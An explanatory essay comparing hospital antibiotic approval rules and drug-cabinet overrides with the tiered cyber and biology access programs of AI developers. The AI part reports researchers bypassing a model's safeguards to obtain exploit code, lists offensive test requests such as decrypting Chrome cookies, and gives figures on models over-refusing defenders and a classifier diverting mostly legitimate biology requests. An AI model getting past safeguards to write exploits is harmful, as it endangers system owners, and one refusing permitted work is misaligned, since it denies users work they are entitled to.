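A specialist who approves a drug by phone often relies on the caller's account of the patient. *Inaccurate Communications in Telephone Calls to an Antimicrobial Stewardship Program* (Linkin, Paris and colleagues, 2006) compared what callers said with the patients' medical records. In 39% of calls (95% confidence interval 31% to 48%), the caller got at least one type of clinically important information wrong, such as which antibiotics the patient was already taking.

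The errors seem to have affected the advice. For *Effect of Communication Errors During Calls to an Antimicrobial Stewardship Program* (Linkin, Fishman and colleagues, 2007), a panel of experts read case summaries based on patients' records and judged the advice approval staff gave in 200 calls. The analysis used only the 163 calls for which the panel agreed on whether the advice was appropriate. The odds of inappropriate advice were 2.2 times as high after an inaccurate call, allowing for other differences between the calls. Errors about laboratory cultures, which identify the bacteria, were most strongly associated with inappropriate advice, with an odds ratio of 7.5.

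Odds ratios can suggest a larger change in probability than they represent. If 20% of the advice after accurate calls was inappropriate, an odds ratio of 2.2 would raise that share to about 35%, and one of 7.5 would raise it to about 65%. The panel's most common reason for judging advice inappropriate was that the patient did not need antimicrobial treatment.

These studies compared calls with medical records, so they cannot establish whether a caller who gave inaccurate information lied to get a drug, misremembered or had not yet seen the latest result. One finding in the 2006 study suggests that dishonesty was not the whole explanation. The odds of an inaccuracy were twice as high when a doctor training in infectious diseases took the call as when a pharmacist did, and callers had no obvious reason to lie more to the doctors. Pharmacists may have checked details more carefully, or they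 may have received simpler requests. Calls from surgical teams also had about twice the odds of an error, perhaps because the person phoning was often passing on someone else's decision.

Linkin and colleagues recommended that callers and approvers confirm critical information before acting on it. They did not test this, but it takes little effort when the approver can open the patient's record and read the culture result during the call. It also works against both mistakes and deliberate misstatements, so the hospital doesn't have to determine which occurred. It works less well for facts that the caller writes into the record, such as the diagnosis.

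### A pseudo-outbreak in Virginia

In May 1998, the rate of hospital-acquired infections at the University of Virginia Hospital in Charlottesville rose by 30% and stayed high, an apparent outbreak. *A pseudo-outbreak of nosocomial infections* (Calfee, Brooks and colleagues, 2003) compared January 1997 to April 1998 with the last eight months of 1998. An extensive investigation found no real outbreak.

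The rise in reported infections had begun in the same month and on the same adult wards as a new antibiotic program. It affected all four major body sites at once, which would be odd for an outbreak with a single source. The surveillance nurses were also reporting more infections based on a doctor's diagnosis and fewer based on specific clinical criteria. The program required doctors to document an infection as the reason for an antibiotic, and they had begun to record infections they would previously have treated without recording.

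The 30% figure overstates how much relabeling took place. According to Hospital Infection Control's *Antibiotic controls set loose a pseudo-outbreak* (2000), the rate rose from 11 to 14.3 infections per 1,000 patient-days, while the number of infections rose from 146 to 171 a month. The two increases differ because the rate also depends on how many patients are in the hospital:

infection rate = infections ÷ patient-days × 1,000

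The number of infections rose by 17%. The rest of the increase in the infection rate came from a fall of about 10% in patient-days, because the hospital was admitting fewer patients and sending them home sooner. David Calfee, who led the investigation, told the newsletter that this fall explained about half of the rise. Relabeling can therefore explain at most the 17% increase in recorded infections, which is still 25 more a month.

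Calfee thought the doctors were treating patients as they had before. They had always given antibiotics to some patients with a fever and no clear source of infection, but now they had to write "pneumonia" or something similar to do so. Reported infections in which the laboratory found no bacteria roughly doubled, which fits this explanation. Some of these diagnoses may have been false, but many were probably honest guesses. The form had no place to record that a doctor was worried but did not yet know the cause, although doctors commonly start antibiotics for that reason.

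The relabeling also distorted the infection rate, which the hospital uses to detect outbreaks. Staff who investigated the apparent outbreak spent their time looking for a source that did not exist. When a restriction depends on a diagnosis, doctors have a reason to record that diagnosis, so the hospital can no longer treat its records as neutral evidence of its patients' health.

The University of Virginia Hospital did not change its antibiotic rules or the way it counted infections. Calfee said that the program was reducing costs and that staff now understood how uncertain some of the diagnoses were. At other hospitals, a pharmacist can compare the doctor's stated reason with the patient's chart, but that takes time, and a doctor who has described an uncertain case in terms that favor approval will often pass the check.

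### Another patient's meropenem

Staff can avoid an approval form if the drug is already on the ward. Burton, O'Driscoll and Fleming interviewed eight doctors, four pharmacists and three nurses at a 350-bed Irish hospital for *The protected antimicrobial process in a University Teaching Hospital* (2022). One pharmacist said that when a doctor prescribed meropenem for a patient, staff could use another patient's approved supply on the ward for a day or more before the pharmacy knew, whether or not the drug was suitable.

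At night, nurses at the hospital took responsibility for finding whatever a doctor had prescribed. They tried other wards, or asked a senior nursing manager to open the pharmacy, even if nobody had completed the form. A nurse in that position can hardly refuse, because she has a doctor's order and an infected patient, and the approval is somebody else's job. One senior doctor questioned whether it made sense to be woken at three in the morning to authorize meropenem.

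Much of the trouble was practical. Wards kept the paper forms in different places, some wards had none, and two versions were in circulation. Some doctors reportedly did not know they needed a form. Junior surgeons said they would not have filled one in without a phone call from the microbiologist. None of this was bad faith, and stricter penalties would not have made the forms easier to find.

The staff wanted a single electronic form that went directly to the pharmacy. The hospital had not yet tried one, but Burton and colleagues cite a study which found that computerized ordering elsewhere improved compliance and increased the share of approvals made within 24 hours. An electronic form would not by itself stop a nurse from borrowing another patient's supply. To prevent that, the hospital would have to track doses by patient or collect leftover doses when a treatment ends.

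### Squeezing the balloon

Doctors can also respond to a restriction by prescribing a different drug. Committees often intend this, as when a hospital makes doctors try a cheaper drug first, but the replacement may cause a new problem. The best-known example comes from a 500-bed community hospital in Queens, New York, where Rahal, Urban and colleagues (1998) compared 1995 with 1996.

*Klebsiella* bacteria can cause pneumonia and bloodstream infections. In 1995, hospital staff found 150 cases of *Klebsiella* resistant to ceftazidime, one of a large family of antibiotics called cephalosporins. Resistance had increased even though doctors had needed approval for the newer cephalosporins for years. In 1996, the hospital extended the approval requirement to nearly all cephalosporins.

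Cephalosporin use fell by 80%, and resistant *Klebsiella* fell by 44% across the hospital and by 87.5% in surgical intensive care. But doctors still needed drugs to treat their patients, and *Controlling Antibiotic Resistance* (Muder, 1998) notes that use of imipenem, a carbapenem like meropenem, rose by 141%. Imipenem-resistant *Pseudomonas*, another dangerous hospital bacterium, rose by 69%. An editorial that Muder quotes compared the result to squeezing a balloon at one end and making the other end bulge.

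Imipenem already required a specialist's approval in both years, although this case is often used to argue for restricting more drugs. There was no obvious bad faith. The specialists could have had a good reason for every approval and still helped resistance spread, because someone who decides about one patient at a time does not see the drug's total use.

It is uncertain whether the hospital ended up better off. Rahal and colleagues thought it did, because the total number of bacteria resistant to several drugs fell and all but one of the resistant *Pseudomonas* samples could still be treated with other antibiotics. Muder was more cautious, because the study did not report deaths, infection rates or total antibiotic use. Cephalosporin use fell by about 4,450 grams a month while imipenem use rose by only 277 grams, so doctors must have either used a lot of other antibiotics or given much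 less treatment.

A different hospital reduced both kinds of drug at once. *Reduction in the incidence of methicillin-resistant Staphylococcus aureus and ceftazidime-resistant Klebsiella pneumoniae* describes how the hospital changed its formulary in 1995 to control an outbreak of another resistant bacterium. Doctors used fewer cephalosporins and less imipenem, clindamycin and vancomycin, and used more antibiotics from the group that includes piperacillin/tazobactam. Both resistant bacteria in the title became less common. This suggests that a committee can do better if it chooses the substitute in advance, though resistance could have increased in bacteria other than these two.

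Similar shifts are common in Latin America too. Restrepo-Arbeláez and colleagues describe a children's hospital in Panama that required approval for a list of antimicrobials and limited each approval to ten days. Use of vancomycin, gentamicin, meropenem and imipenem fell, while use of amikacin, piperacillin/tazobactam, cefepime and levofloxacin rose. A hospital in Ecuador required approval for carbapenems. Imipenem use fell by about four standard daily doses per 100 bed-days, but meropenem use rose slightly, even though it is also a carbapenem.

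When restricting some antibiotics shifts prescribing to others, hospitals usually respond by monitoring all antibiotics, not only the restricted ones. *Study Protocol on Antimicrobial Stewardship in a Tertiary Respiratory Referral Hospital* (Jamaati, Dastan and colleagues, 2018) describes a plan to do this in Iran. Monitoring total use reveals the shift but doesn't reverse it, so the committee still has to decide whether it prefers the new pattern of use to the old one.

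### Late first doses

Restriction can also harm patients when everyone follows the rules. *Impact of a Restrictive Antimicrobial Policy on the Process and Timing of Antimicrobial Administration* (Winters, Thiemann and Brotman, 2010) measured how long patients at Johns Hopkins Hospital waited for antimicrobials that doctors had ordered "stat", meaning at once. Between 8 a.m. and 10 p.m., doctors needed approval to give restricted drugs, but at night they could give a first dose without it. The study covered 24 intravenous drugs and 3,251 patients over a year.

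| Urgent first doses | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted drug, given more than 1 hour after the order | 46.1% | 38.8% |
| Unrestricted drug, given more than 1 hour after the order | 36.4% | 36.6% |
| Restricted drug, given more than 2 hours after the order | 24.0% | 16.4% |
| Unrestricted drug, given more than 2 hours after the order | 15.1% | 14.3% |

With the unrestricted drugs as the comparison group, a difference-in-differences calculation gives a rough estimate of how the approval rule affected delays of more than an hour:

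(46.1 − 38.8) − (36.4 − 36.6) = 7.5 percentage points

The same calculation for delays of more than two hours gives 6.8 percentage points. The rule seems to have pushed about one in 13 urgent daytime orders for restricted drugs past one hour, and nearly as many past two hours. Other causes accounted for much more of the delay, since more than a third of the unrestricted doses were also late.

The true effect on the sickest patients could be larger. The data excluded intensive care units, which did not yet use the computer system that supplied it, and doses given more than four hours after the order, because the patient's condition might have changed or the recorded time might have been wrong. On the other hand, doctors sometimes order a drug urgently when the infection is mild. Winters and colleagues did not measure whether the delays harmed anyone, but some risk is plausible because guidelines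 call for giving patients with sepsis antibiotics within an hour of diagnosis. For this reason, *What every intensivist must know about antimicrobial stewardship* warns against relying mainly on restriction in intensive care.

Winters and colleagues suggested letting every urgent first dose go ahead and requiring approval for the next one. Their night data support this, since restricted drugs were delayed about as often as unrestricted ones when the first dose was exempt. Exempting the first dose would also remove any reason to wait until 10 p.m. However, specialists would lose their influence over the first choice of drug, and that influence was the main advantage of approval in the later Johns Hopkins trial of approval and audit.

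Exempting the first dose from approval can also delay a later dose instead. At Barnes-Jewish Hospital, where doctors could start some drugs for up to 24 hours without approval, Smith and colleagues studied patients whose treatment a specialist later approved. All of the initial orders had met the hospital's criteria, yet 24% of these patients had an interruption in treatment. To prevent missed doses, Montefiore's policy makes the ward team responsible for getting an approval that lasts until the specialist's full consultation.

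A safer arrangement continues the drug until a specialist has reviewed the case. *Impact of an Antimicrobial Stewardship Program on the Incidence of Carbapenem Resistant Gram-Negative Bacilli* describes a hospital in Andalusia, in southern Spain, that does this for carbapenems. A specialist reviews the order the same day, or on the next working day after a weekend. If the review is late, the patient may get an unnecessary dose but won't miss one they need. A hospital that restricts a drug because it is toxic might instead withhold it until the review.

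Johns Hopkins also tried to speed up approvals. Infection Control Today describes an online tool that sent each request to the specialists' pagers and email and reminded them of pending requests. Spending on restricted antimicrobials fell by 21%, which the researchers attributed to fewer unnecessary prescriptions. The faster process therefore did not simply make the drugs easier to get, but the drop in spending does not show that patients received their first doses sooner.

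### Trust between specialists and ward teams

Requiring approval for restricted drugs lets one doctor refuse another, who is often more senior. This can damage trust between them, which researchers have measured much less carefully than drug use.

In the Irish interviews, a consultant said that opposing a colleague's prescription was "a major challenge at times". A junior doctor pointed out that a senior doctor could go ahead even if the microbiologist disagreed. But most of the junior doctors said their teams usually accepted the specialists' advice, and staff thought the process worked partly because the specialists were approachable and often on the wards. The interviews lasted only 8 to 15 minutes, some staff knew the interviewer, and the interviewees included members of the approving team, so people may have been more polite than usual.

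In the Andalusian program, 97.9% of prescribers were satisfied. This is encouraging for a hospital that wants to release the drug first and discuss the prescription later, but the program also offered training and updated guidelines, and nobody asked these doctors about a stricter version.

Loss of trust can affect the quality of advice as well as morale. A specialist on the phone depends on what the caller mentions, and a doctor who expects an argument may mention less or call after hours. The restriction then works worst with the doctors who most need advice. No study here followed the same doctors long enough to show this, but it would help explain why the hospitals with the best reports tend to have specialists who come in person.

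### Overrides and the Vanderbilt death

An override is a permitted way to obtain a restricted item without the usual approval, normally in an emergency. Many hospital wards keep drugs in automated dispensing cabinets, which are locked, computer-controlled drawers. A nurse can usually take a drug only after a pharmacist checks the doctor's order. With an override, the nurse can take it immediately, and the cabinet records the withdrawal.

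Hospitals need a way to override the drug cabinet's restrictions because some emergencies leave no time for a pharmacist's check. A patient who can't breathe may need a tube in the windpipe within minutes, and doctors often give a paralyzing drug to insert it. Waiting for a pharmacist to read the order before the cabinet opens could kill that patient. But an override is also the quickest way to deal with a slow pharmacy, a faulty connection or a drug that nurses can't find on the screen. If nurses use overrides for these reasons every day, the on-screen warning no longer signals anything unusual, and the list of overrides becomes too long to review properly.

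In December 2017, a 75-year-old patient at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville was anxious about an upcoming scan. A doctor ordered Versed, a brand of the sedative midazolam. The nurse, RaDonda Vaught, typed "VE" into a drug cabinet in the intensive care unit, but the cabinet listed the drug under its generic name. She used the override, typed the same two letters, and took out vecuronium, which paralyzes the muscles used for breathing. She gave it to the patient in the scanning area, where nobody was monitoring the patient's breathing. The patient died the next day.

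Vaught missed several warnings. The vial's cap identified the drug as a paralyzing agent, and vecuronium is a powder that must be mixed, while midazolam is a liquid. In 2022 a jury convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult, and a judge sentenced her to three years' probation. She admitted her mistake from the start. She told the state nursing board that nurses at Vanderbilt used overrides every day, and that at the time they could not even get a bag of fluids without one.

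The nurse's carelessness and the hospital's habits both contributed to the death. She wanted a drug that a doctor had ordered and that a search for "midazolam" would have found, and she was not trying to evade a restriction. A nurse who overrides the cabinet for every bag of fluids learns that nothing bad follows, and is less likely to stop and look at what comes out than one who does it once a year for a dying patient. The hospital also kept vecuronium in intensive care, but that safeguard failed because it protects patients only if the drug stays there.

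The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American nonprofit, has since urged hospitals to make nurses type at least five letters of a drug's name, and cabinet manufacturers have added this feature. It would probably have prevented this mix-up, since "VERSE" does not match vecuronium. But it does not restore the pharmacist's check or address why nurses use overrides so often. If most overrides happen because the pharmacy is slow, the hospital has to speed up the pharmacy to reduce them.

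Hospitals can also limit which drugs an override will release, and store paralyzing drugs in sealed, clearly labeled kits for inserting breathing tubes. Montefiore's two-dose release for doctors who cannot reach a specialist is narrower. Phoning the pharmacy first would take too long for a patient who has stopped breathing, but it is workable for a drug that can wait an hour. The next morning's list of cases is also more likely to be short enough for someone to read.

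## How AI developers tier access for customers

Nurses turn to overrides when a lock gets in the way of routine work, and AI models have similarly obstructed people who defend computer networks. Many of these defenders faced high refusal rates from the leading models in the summer of 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). A developer cannot easily tell a defender's request from an attacker's. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, gives the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code" in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). That request could come from an owner who wants to repair the code or an intruder who wants a way in.

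Anthropic and OpenAI both let anyone use the ordinary version of a model, and they loosen restrictions for customers who prove who they are and what they do, but only in the customer's own field. Each company has separate arrangements for cybersecurity and for the life sciences.

### One model under two names

A customer who moves from Claude Fable 5.2 to Claude Mythos 5.2 gains permissions but keeps the same underlying model. Those permissions are more useful in some customers' fields than in others.

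Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives scores for both versions on a set of scientific tasks for agents, with Fable 5.2 at 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 at 75.3%. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks on which Fable's safeguards intervene. The safeguards therefore have very little effect on the average score across many kinds of science, but they would hinder a virologist much more, because a virologist's questions mostly fall in a restricted area.

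Restricting only the strongest model would achieve little, because slightly weaker models have many of the same skills. On a test of designing proteins that bind to a chosen target, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% without its safeguards, and Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1%. On a test of rediscovering known software flaws, Opus scored 81.3% and Mythos scored 89.6%. Anthropic's cybersecurity program therefore covers Opus and Sonnet models as well as Mythos. A hospital would have the same problem if it required approval for meropenem but let doctors order imipenem freely.

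Anthropic has opened Mythos to more customers in stages. When Mythos 5 came out in June 2026, only selected biology researchers and members of Project Glasswing could use it (HLTH, 2026). Project Glasswing is Anthropic's program for organizations that defend important software, and it had recently added about 150 of them in over fifteen countries. In August, Anthropic also began offering the model's cybersecurity skills through partner companies (ThaiCERT, *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense*, 2026).

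### Export controls in June 2026

The US government interrupted this expansion almost immediately after Mythos 5's release. DIGIT reports that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) reports that on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1.

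Mythos 5 came back more slowly than Fable 5. The government approved access for a group of US organizations on June 26, and Anthropic then had to keep working with officials to restore it for other Glasswing partners in the US and abroad. Lawfare adds that OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and calls the result a licensing system in practice.

Anthropic said that several other models, including its older Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerability. If so, the withdrawal did little to keep that flaw from attackers. But a technique that gets past the safeguards on an easy request might also work on a harder one that only Fable 5 could answer, so the government had some reason to worry. The case for withdrawing Mythos 5 is weaker. The Glasswing partners already had the model without its cybersecurity safeguards, so a way around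 those safeguards gave them nothing new. For at least two weeks, they also lost a tool for finding flaws in software that many other people rely on.

### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic at first gave every approved security customer the same access. Since October 6, 2026, its Cyber Verification Program has had three access tiers. In the table, a penetration test is an attempt to break into a system with its owner's permission, and an exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw.

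| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to attacks, analyzing harmful software, checking suspected vulnerabilities | Authorized penetration tests, building attack tools, developing exploits | Authorized attack tests on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
| Who can apply | Individuals and organizations | Organizations | Organizations |
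| Maximum number of users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, though reviews now take longer | None |

Anthropic asks for more evidence at higher tiers. An individual who applies for Defense Access shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organization gives its legal name, address and registration number. Both describe their security work.

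The evidence required for Red Team Access depends on the kind of applicant. An established testing firm needs one item from a short list, such as a recognized accreditation or a recent credit in the public register of software flaws for reporting a vulnerability. A smaller firm without any of these must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two testers with certificates in offensive security, publish information about its services, and supply a client reference or a redacted document from a recent job. A company's in-house team must prove that the company has a serious security program, name the team and its leader, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It must also show its members' competence through certificates, published work or a redacted test report.

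Specialized Access is for teams that test systems such as power grids, flight software and the networks that banks use to pay each other. Applicants must show that they have the authority to test them and explain what work they cannot do with Red Team Access. Anthropic reviews each application together with the US government. A company does not qualify just because it runs a power grid, since most of its security staff only need Defense Access.

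Anthropic also sets conditions on the customer's security, since a thief who took over an approved account would get the same permissions as its owner. Organizations in the lowest tier must use multi-factor authentication and, at least every seven days, replace the keys that let their software connect to Claude. From December 15, 2026, they may no longer use long-lived keys. The upper tiers also require background checks, devices that the organization controls, and limits on outgoing network traffic.

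In the upper tiers, only people on the team named in the application may have access. On Anthropic's developer platform, every administrator counts toward the limit, even those who don't use the model for security work. An organization that exceeds its limit loses access in every workspace until it is back within it. This is stricter than most hospital rules, since a pharmacy that found one unauthorized order for meropenem would be unlikely to stop supplying the drug to the whole hospital.

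Some uses are banned in every tier:

- mass destruction of data or devices
- denial-of-service attacks, which make a system unusable by overwhelming it
- damage in the physical world
- extortion
- election interference
- any request with stated malicious intent

The last ban will mostly catch careless people, because an attacker who has passed verification is unlikely to announce a motive. The safeguards for other fields stay on, so a penetration tester has no more access to restricted biology than anyone else.

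Approval normally covers only work on the customer's own systems. A firm that wants to use Claude on behalf of clients must apply again for each service. Its staff must run the model and review the results, and the client may not send requests or see the model's raw output. Anthropic also accepts some defensive products that clients operate themselves, but not yet any that let clients direct the model.

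Applicants for a higher tier who qualify for a lower one get the lower one while Anthropic continues its review. If Anthropic turns them down, they can reapply after seven days with better evidence. The program rules do not describe an appeal to anyone else, whereas a doctor at the University of Toledo Medical Center can take some refusals to an official outside the pharmacy. Under the program rules, Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies.

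### OpenAI's Trusted Access and Daybreak

OpenAI began with a pilot called Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, when it considered GPT-5.3-Codex its most capable model for cybersecurity. Customers who verified themselves faced fewer blocks, and researchers who needed a still more permissive model could ask to join an invitation-only program. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes how the company expanded its Daybreak program for defenders in August and divided it into two tiers. OpenAI recommends Daybreak Blue for most defenders. Daybreak Red is for teams that look for unknown vulnerabilities, develop exploits or test systems by attacking them.

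The tiers differ because OpenAI restricts its models in two ways. Separate systems screen requests before or after they reach the model, and Daybreak Blue removes that screening for security work. OpenAI also trains the model itself to refuse some requests, which it still does without the screening. For Daybreak Red, the company therefore trained a different model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, to refuse less often.

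OpenAI measured the effect with a set of advanced requests, including some to bypass a login or gain administrator privileges. One asked for a program to bypass the password store on a Mac and decrypt Chrome's saved cookies. The table shows how often each model complied.

| Model and access | Share of advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
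| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Daybreak Blue gave customers almost no benefit on these requests. The test is a poor measure of its value for everyday defensive work, because OpenAI chose requests that it mostly wants to keep for the higher tier. But it shows that a model can still refuse requests after the developer has approved the customer and removed the screening. Users of GPT-5.5-Cyber had also complained of refusals, even though they had the highest tier.

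Retraining also changes what a model is good at. GPT-5.6-Cyber was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at turning known vulnerabilities into working exploits. It was worse on a test of finding and reporting vulnerabilities, which OpenAI attributes to its reports sometimes being shorter and less detailed. GPT-5.6 Sol also did better within the standard number of steps on a harder test involving the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs from websites. Customers in the higher tier thus get a more compliant model that is not always more capable. Anthropic avoids this problem because Fable and Mythos share the same weights.

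OpenAI admits individuals as well as organizations to both tiers. It controls access through identity checks, account security, monitoring, limits on use and signed legal statements. Since September 1, it has also required individuals to log in with a hardware security key. OpenAI warns that a model with fewer safeguards could do damage even when the user is honest, so it urges customers to run agents in isolated environments, specify which systems the agents may access, and turn on an automatic review that can block destructive actions. Much of this is advice, so a customer who passes every identity check can still give an agent too much freedom.

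In November OpenAI added GPT-6 Cyber, a security-tuned version of its GPT-6 Astra model. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that the model reproduced 1,724 vulnerabilities in Linux, the operating system that runs most servers, and wrote working exploits for 948 of them. GPT-5.6 Sol had managed 166 with the same tools. OpenAI rates the new model Critical for cybersecurity, the top level on its own scale of dangerous capabilities and one level above its rating for GPT-5.6-Cyber.

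OpenAI responded to the higher rating by requiring organizations that already have Daybreak Red to get separate permission for the model, according to TrustList's *GPT-6-Cyber*. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, reports that only a small number of customers could use it at first, because of concern that it could supercharge cyberattacks in the wrong hands. OpenAI plans to extend access to all Daybreak Red customers, so the extra approval may be temporary. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, the company also trained the model to stay within the scope that a researcher sets. This training addresses risk from the agent as well as from its user.

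OpenAI's earlier rules for Trusted Access did not let customers extend their access to clients or build it into products. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* describes how companies without their own security team can hire one of OpenAI's Daybreak partners to use the restricted models on their behalf. This resembles Anthropic's rule for client work, in which a vetted firm operates the model and the client receives the findings.

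### Biology and the August classifier change

Anthropic deliberately made Fable 5's first biology classifier too broad. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company would otherwise have had to delay the model for weeks or months while it refined the classifier. People in other fields got the model sooner, but the broad classifier made it less useful to biologists.

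In August, Anthropic replaced the classifier. Staff rewrote its rules to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts inside and outside the company, produced new training data from the rules, and retrained it. These changes produced the drop of about 85% in biology fallbacks, in which a weaker model answers instead.

That figure gives a rough idea of how often the first version diverted legitimate requests. For every 100 requests the old classifier diverted, the new one would divert about 15. Anthropic checked that the new version still generally catches harmful requests and dual-use ones, meaning those that could serve good or bad ends. If it does, the company itself considers nearly all of the other 85 acceptable, so the old classifier diverted at least five or six acceptable requests for every one that Anthropic meant to divert.

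The improvement mainly helped people with everyday questions, such as patients trying to understand a lab result, students, and doctors doing clinical work. Anthropic accepts that Fable 5, which still blocked dual-use requests, was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Legitimate and harmful requests are hard to tell apart. In Anthropic's example, scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash, and a question about how to isolate them could come from a drug company or a poisoner.

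The change's effect on safety is harder to judge because Anthropic published the drop in fallbacks but not how many dangerous requests the new classifier misses. A classifier can block fewer harmless requests just by blocking fewer requests overall, so outsiders need both numbers to tell whether this one got better at distinguishing harmless requests from dangerous ones.

Professional biologists need separate permission. In late August, they were still limited to Opus-class models while Anthropic worked with the US government on an access program, according to the company's *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026). Anthropic has since opened the Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives life science professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that allow more biology work.

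OpenAI's *Life science research special access program* is for selected institutions that already have a service agreement with the company. OpenAI reviews their biosafety, security and intended use before letting its models give them more detailed answers in dual-use areas. An institution that handles dangerous organisms probably already has a safety committee and locked laboratories, so OpenAI can rely partly on the institution's own controls, which a scientist without an institution can't offer.

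### Purpose, person and monitoring

Hospitals set conditions on what a restricted drug may treat, who may prescribe it and how the patient is monitored. AI developers set much the same kinds of conditions in their tiered access programs.

| Program | Purpose | Person | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Defensive security work | Verified identity | Stored data, automatic flags and human review |
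| Anthropic, Red Team and Specialized Access | Attack tests that someone with authority has approved | Proof of skill or standing, background checks, a named team | The same |
| Anthropic, Life Sciences Verification Program | Biology-related work | Life science professionals | Data stored for 30 days by default for Mythos models |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Authorized defensive work | Verified identity, signed legal statements | OpenAI monitors use |
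| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Authorized vulnerability research and attack tests | The same, with further approval for GPT-6 Cyber | The same |

The companies can check an applicant's identity and credentials most reliably, because passports, business registrations and professional accreditations come from someone other than the applicant. Anthropic tells applicants that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. A certificate in penetration testing shows that someone can break into computers, but it is much weaker evidence that they should be allowed to. Background checks partly fill that gap, although the organization runs them itself and only attests to Anthropic that it has done so.

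Purpose is much harder to check. In security work, the most important fact is whether the system's owner has agreed to the test. Without that agreement, the same request can be a crime. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* counts dual-use work as abuse if the customer lacks authorization or goes beyond it. Anthropic asks in-house teams to confirm that someone approves each test in advance. Neither rule requires the company to see the owner's permission before the model helps with a particular test, so a dishonest customer could falsely claim to have it, much as a doctor could write a false diagnosis on an order for a restricted drug.

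Monitoring partly makes up for this. A pharmacist sees one order at a time, whereas a developer that stores a customer's requests and the model's answers can review weeks of work. A customer who was approved to defend one company but keeps asking about another company's systems would stand out. This review is closer to audit and feedback than to preauthorization, although the classifiers can also block requests outside the customer's tier as they arrive.

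However, Anthropic does not monitor every customer in this way. An organization that already has an exemption from data retention for Fable or Mythos models can keep it for internal work under the cybersecurity program. On Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service for AI models, only organizations with this exemption can use the program, because Bedrock does not yet support the human review of automatic safety flags that the program normally requires. Anthropic plans to close this gap in monitoring with a system that runs automatic checks on data in the customer's own storage.

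### Who is left out

Large companies can meet these conditions more easily than small ones. O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, accepts that OpenAI had to restrict GPT-6 Cyber but objects to who benefits. Companies that can afford demanding contracts protect their own systems first. Those systems depend on open-source software, which volunteers often maintain without a security budget. Attackers with similar tools could target that software.

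The objection is weaker for the lower tiers. Open-source maintainers and independent researchers can apply for Anthropic's Defense Access on an ordinary paid plan, and the company aims to decide within two days. In August it set up a $35 million fund of usage credits to help open-source developers fix vulnerabilities. OpenAI committed $10 million in credits to defenders when it began its pilot.

The objection is stronger at the higher tiers. Individuals cannot apply for Red Team Access, whatever their skill, and a firm less than a year old needs an accreditation or similar proof to qualify. An independent researcher can use Claude to check a suspected flaw but cannot get access to the tier that covers exploit development, and a working exploit is sometimes the only way to persuade a software company that a flaw is serious. Price also matters. GPT-6 Cyber costs $20 per million tokens (fragments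 of words) that a customer sends and $100 per million that the model returns, compared with $8 and $40 for Mythos 5.2.

O'Shei also argues that screening customers gives only temporary protection, because equally capable models will eventually be widely available. OpenAI largely agrees. It expected from the start that many models with strong cybersecurity skills would soon be available, including some that anyone can download, and it presented early access as a head start for defenders. Whether the head start justifies its drawbacks depends on how many flaws people fix before it ends. By August, GPT-5.6-Cyber had identified more than 400 vulnerabilities in the core of one popular operating system that could let a user gain unauthorized privileges. A volunteer maintainer who receives a long list of such reports may need money and help with repairs more than access to the model that found the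 flaws.

Researchers in biology and chemistry have a different complaint, because their questions were among those Fable 5 rerouted in June. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* describes a swift backlash from AI researchers to a launch that promoted the model for drug discovery. In August Anthropic offered free and discounted subscriptions to 10,000 scientists, but the biologists and chemists among them still could not use its best model for their own subjects. A capable older model still answered their questions, so they lost less than they would have from an outright refusal. The loss was probably greatest on the hardest problems, where the newer model helps most.

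### What the companies have measured

The clearest results so far concern how the restricted models can help defenders. GPT-6 Cyber produced evidence for 81 previously unknown vulnerabilities in Firefox that its maker, Mozilla, classed as high severity, and Mozilla began releasing fixes soon after receiving the reports. Earlier, OpenAI's researchers used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two flaws in Chrome that an attacker could have combined, and Google fixed the vulnerability they reported.

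These are real benefits, and attackers who might have found the flaws first can no longer use them. But the developer's own staff could have used the models this way without giving any customer access. There is much less evidence about customers. Jared Atkinson of the security company SpecterOps told OpenAI that GPT-5.6-Cyber had needed less than a day for some tasks that earlier models had failed to complete in weeks of on-and-off attempts. His comment describes one team's experience, and OpenAI selected it for its own announcement.

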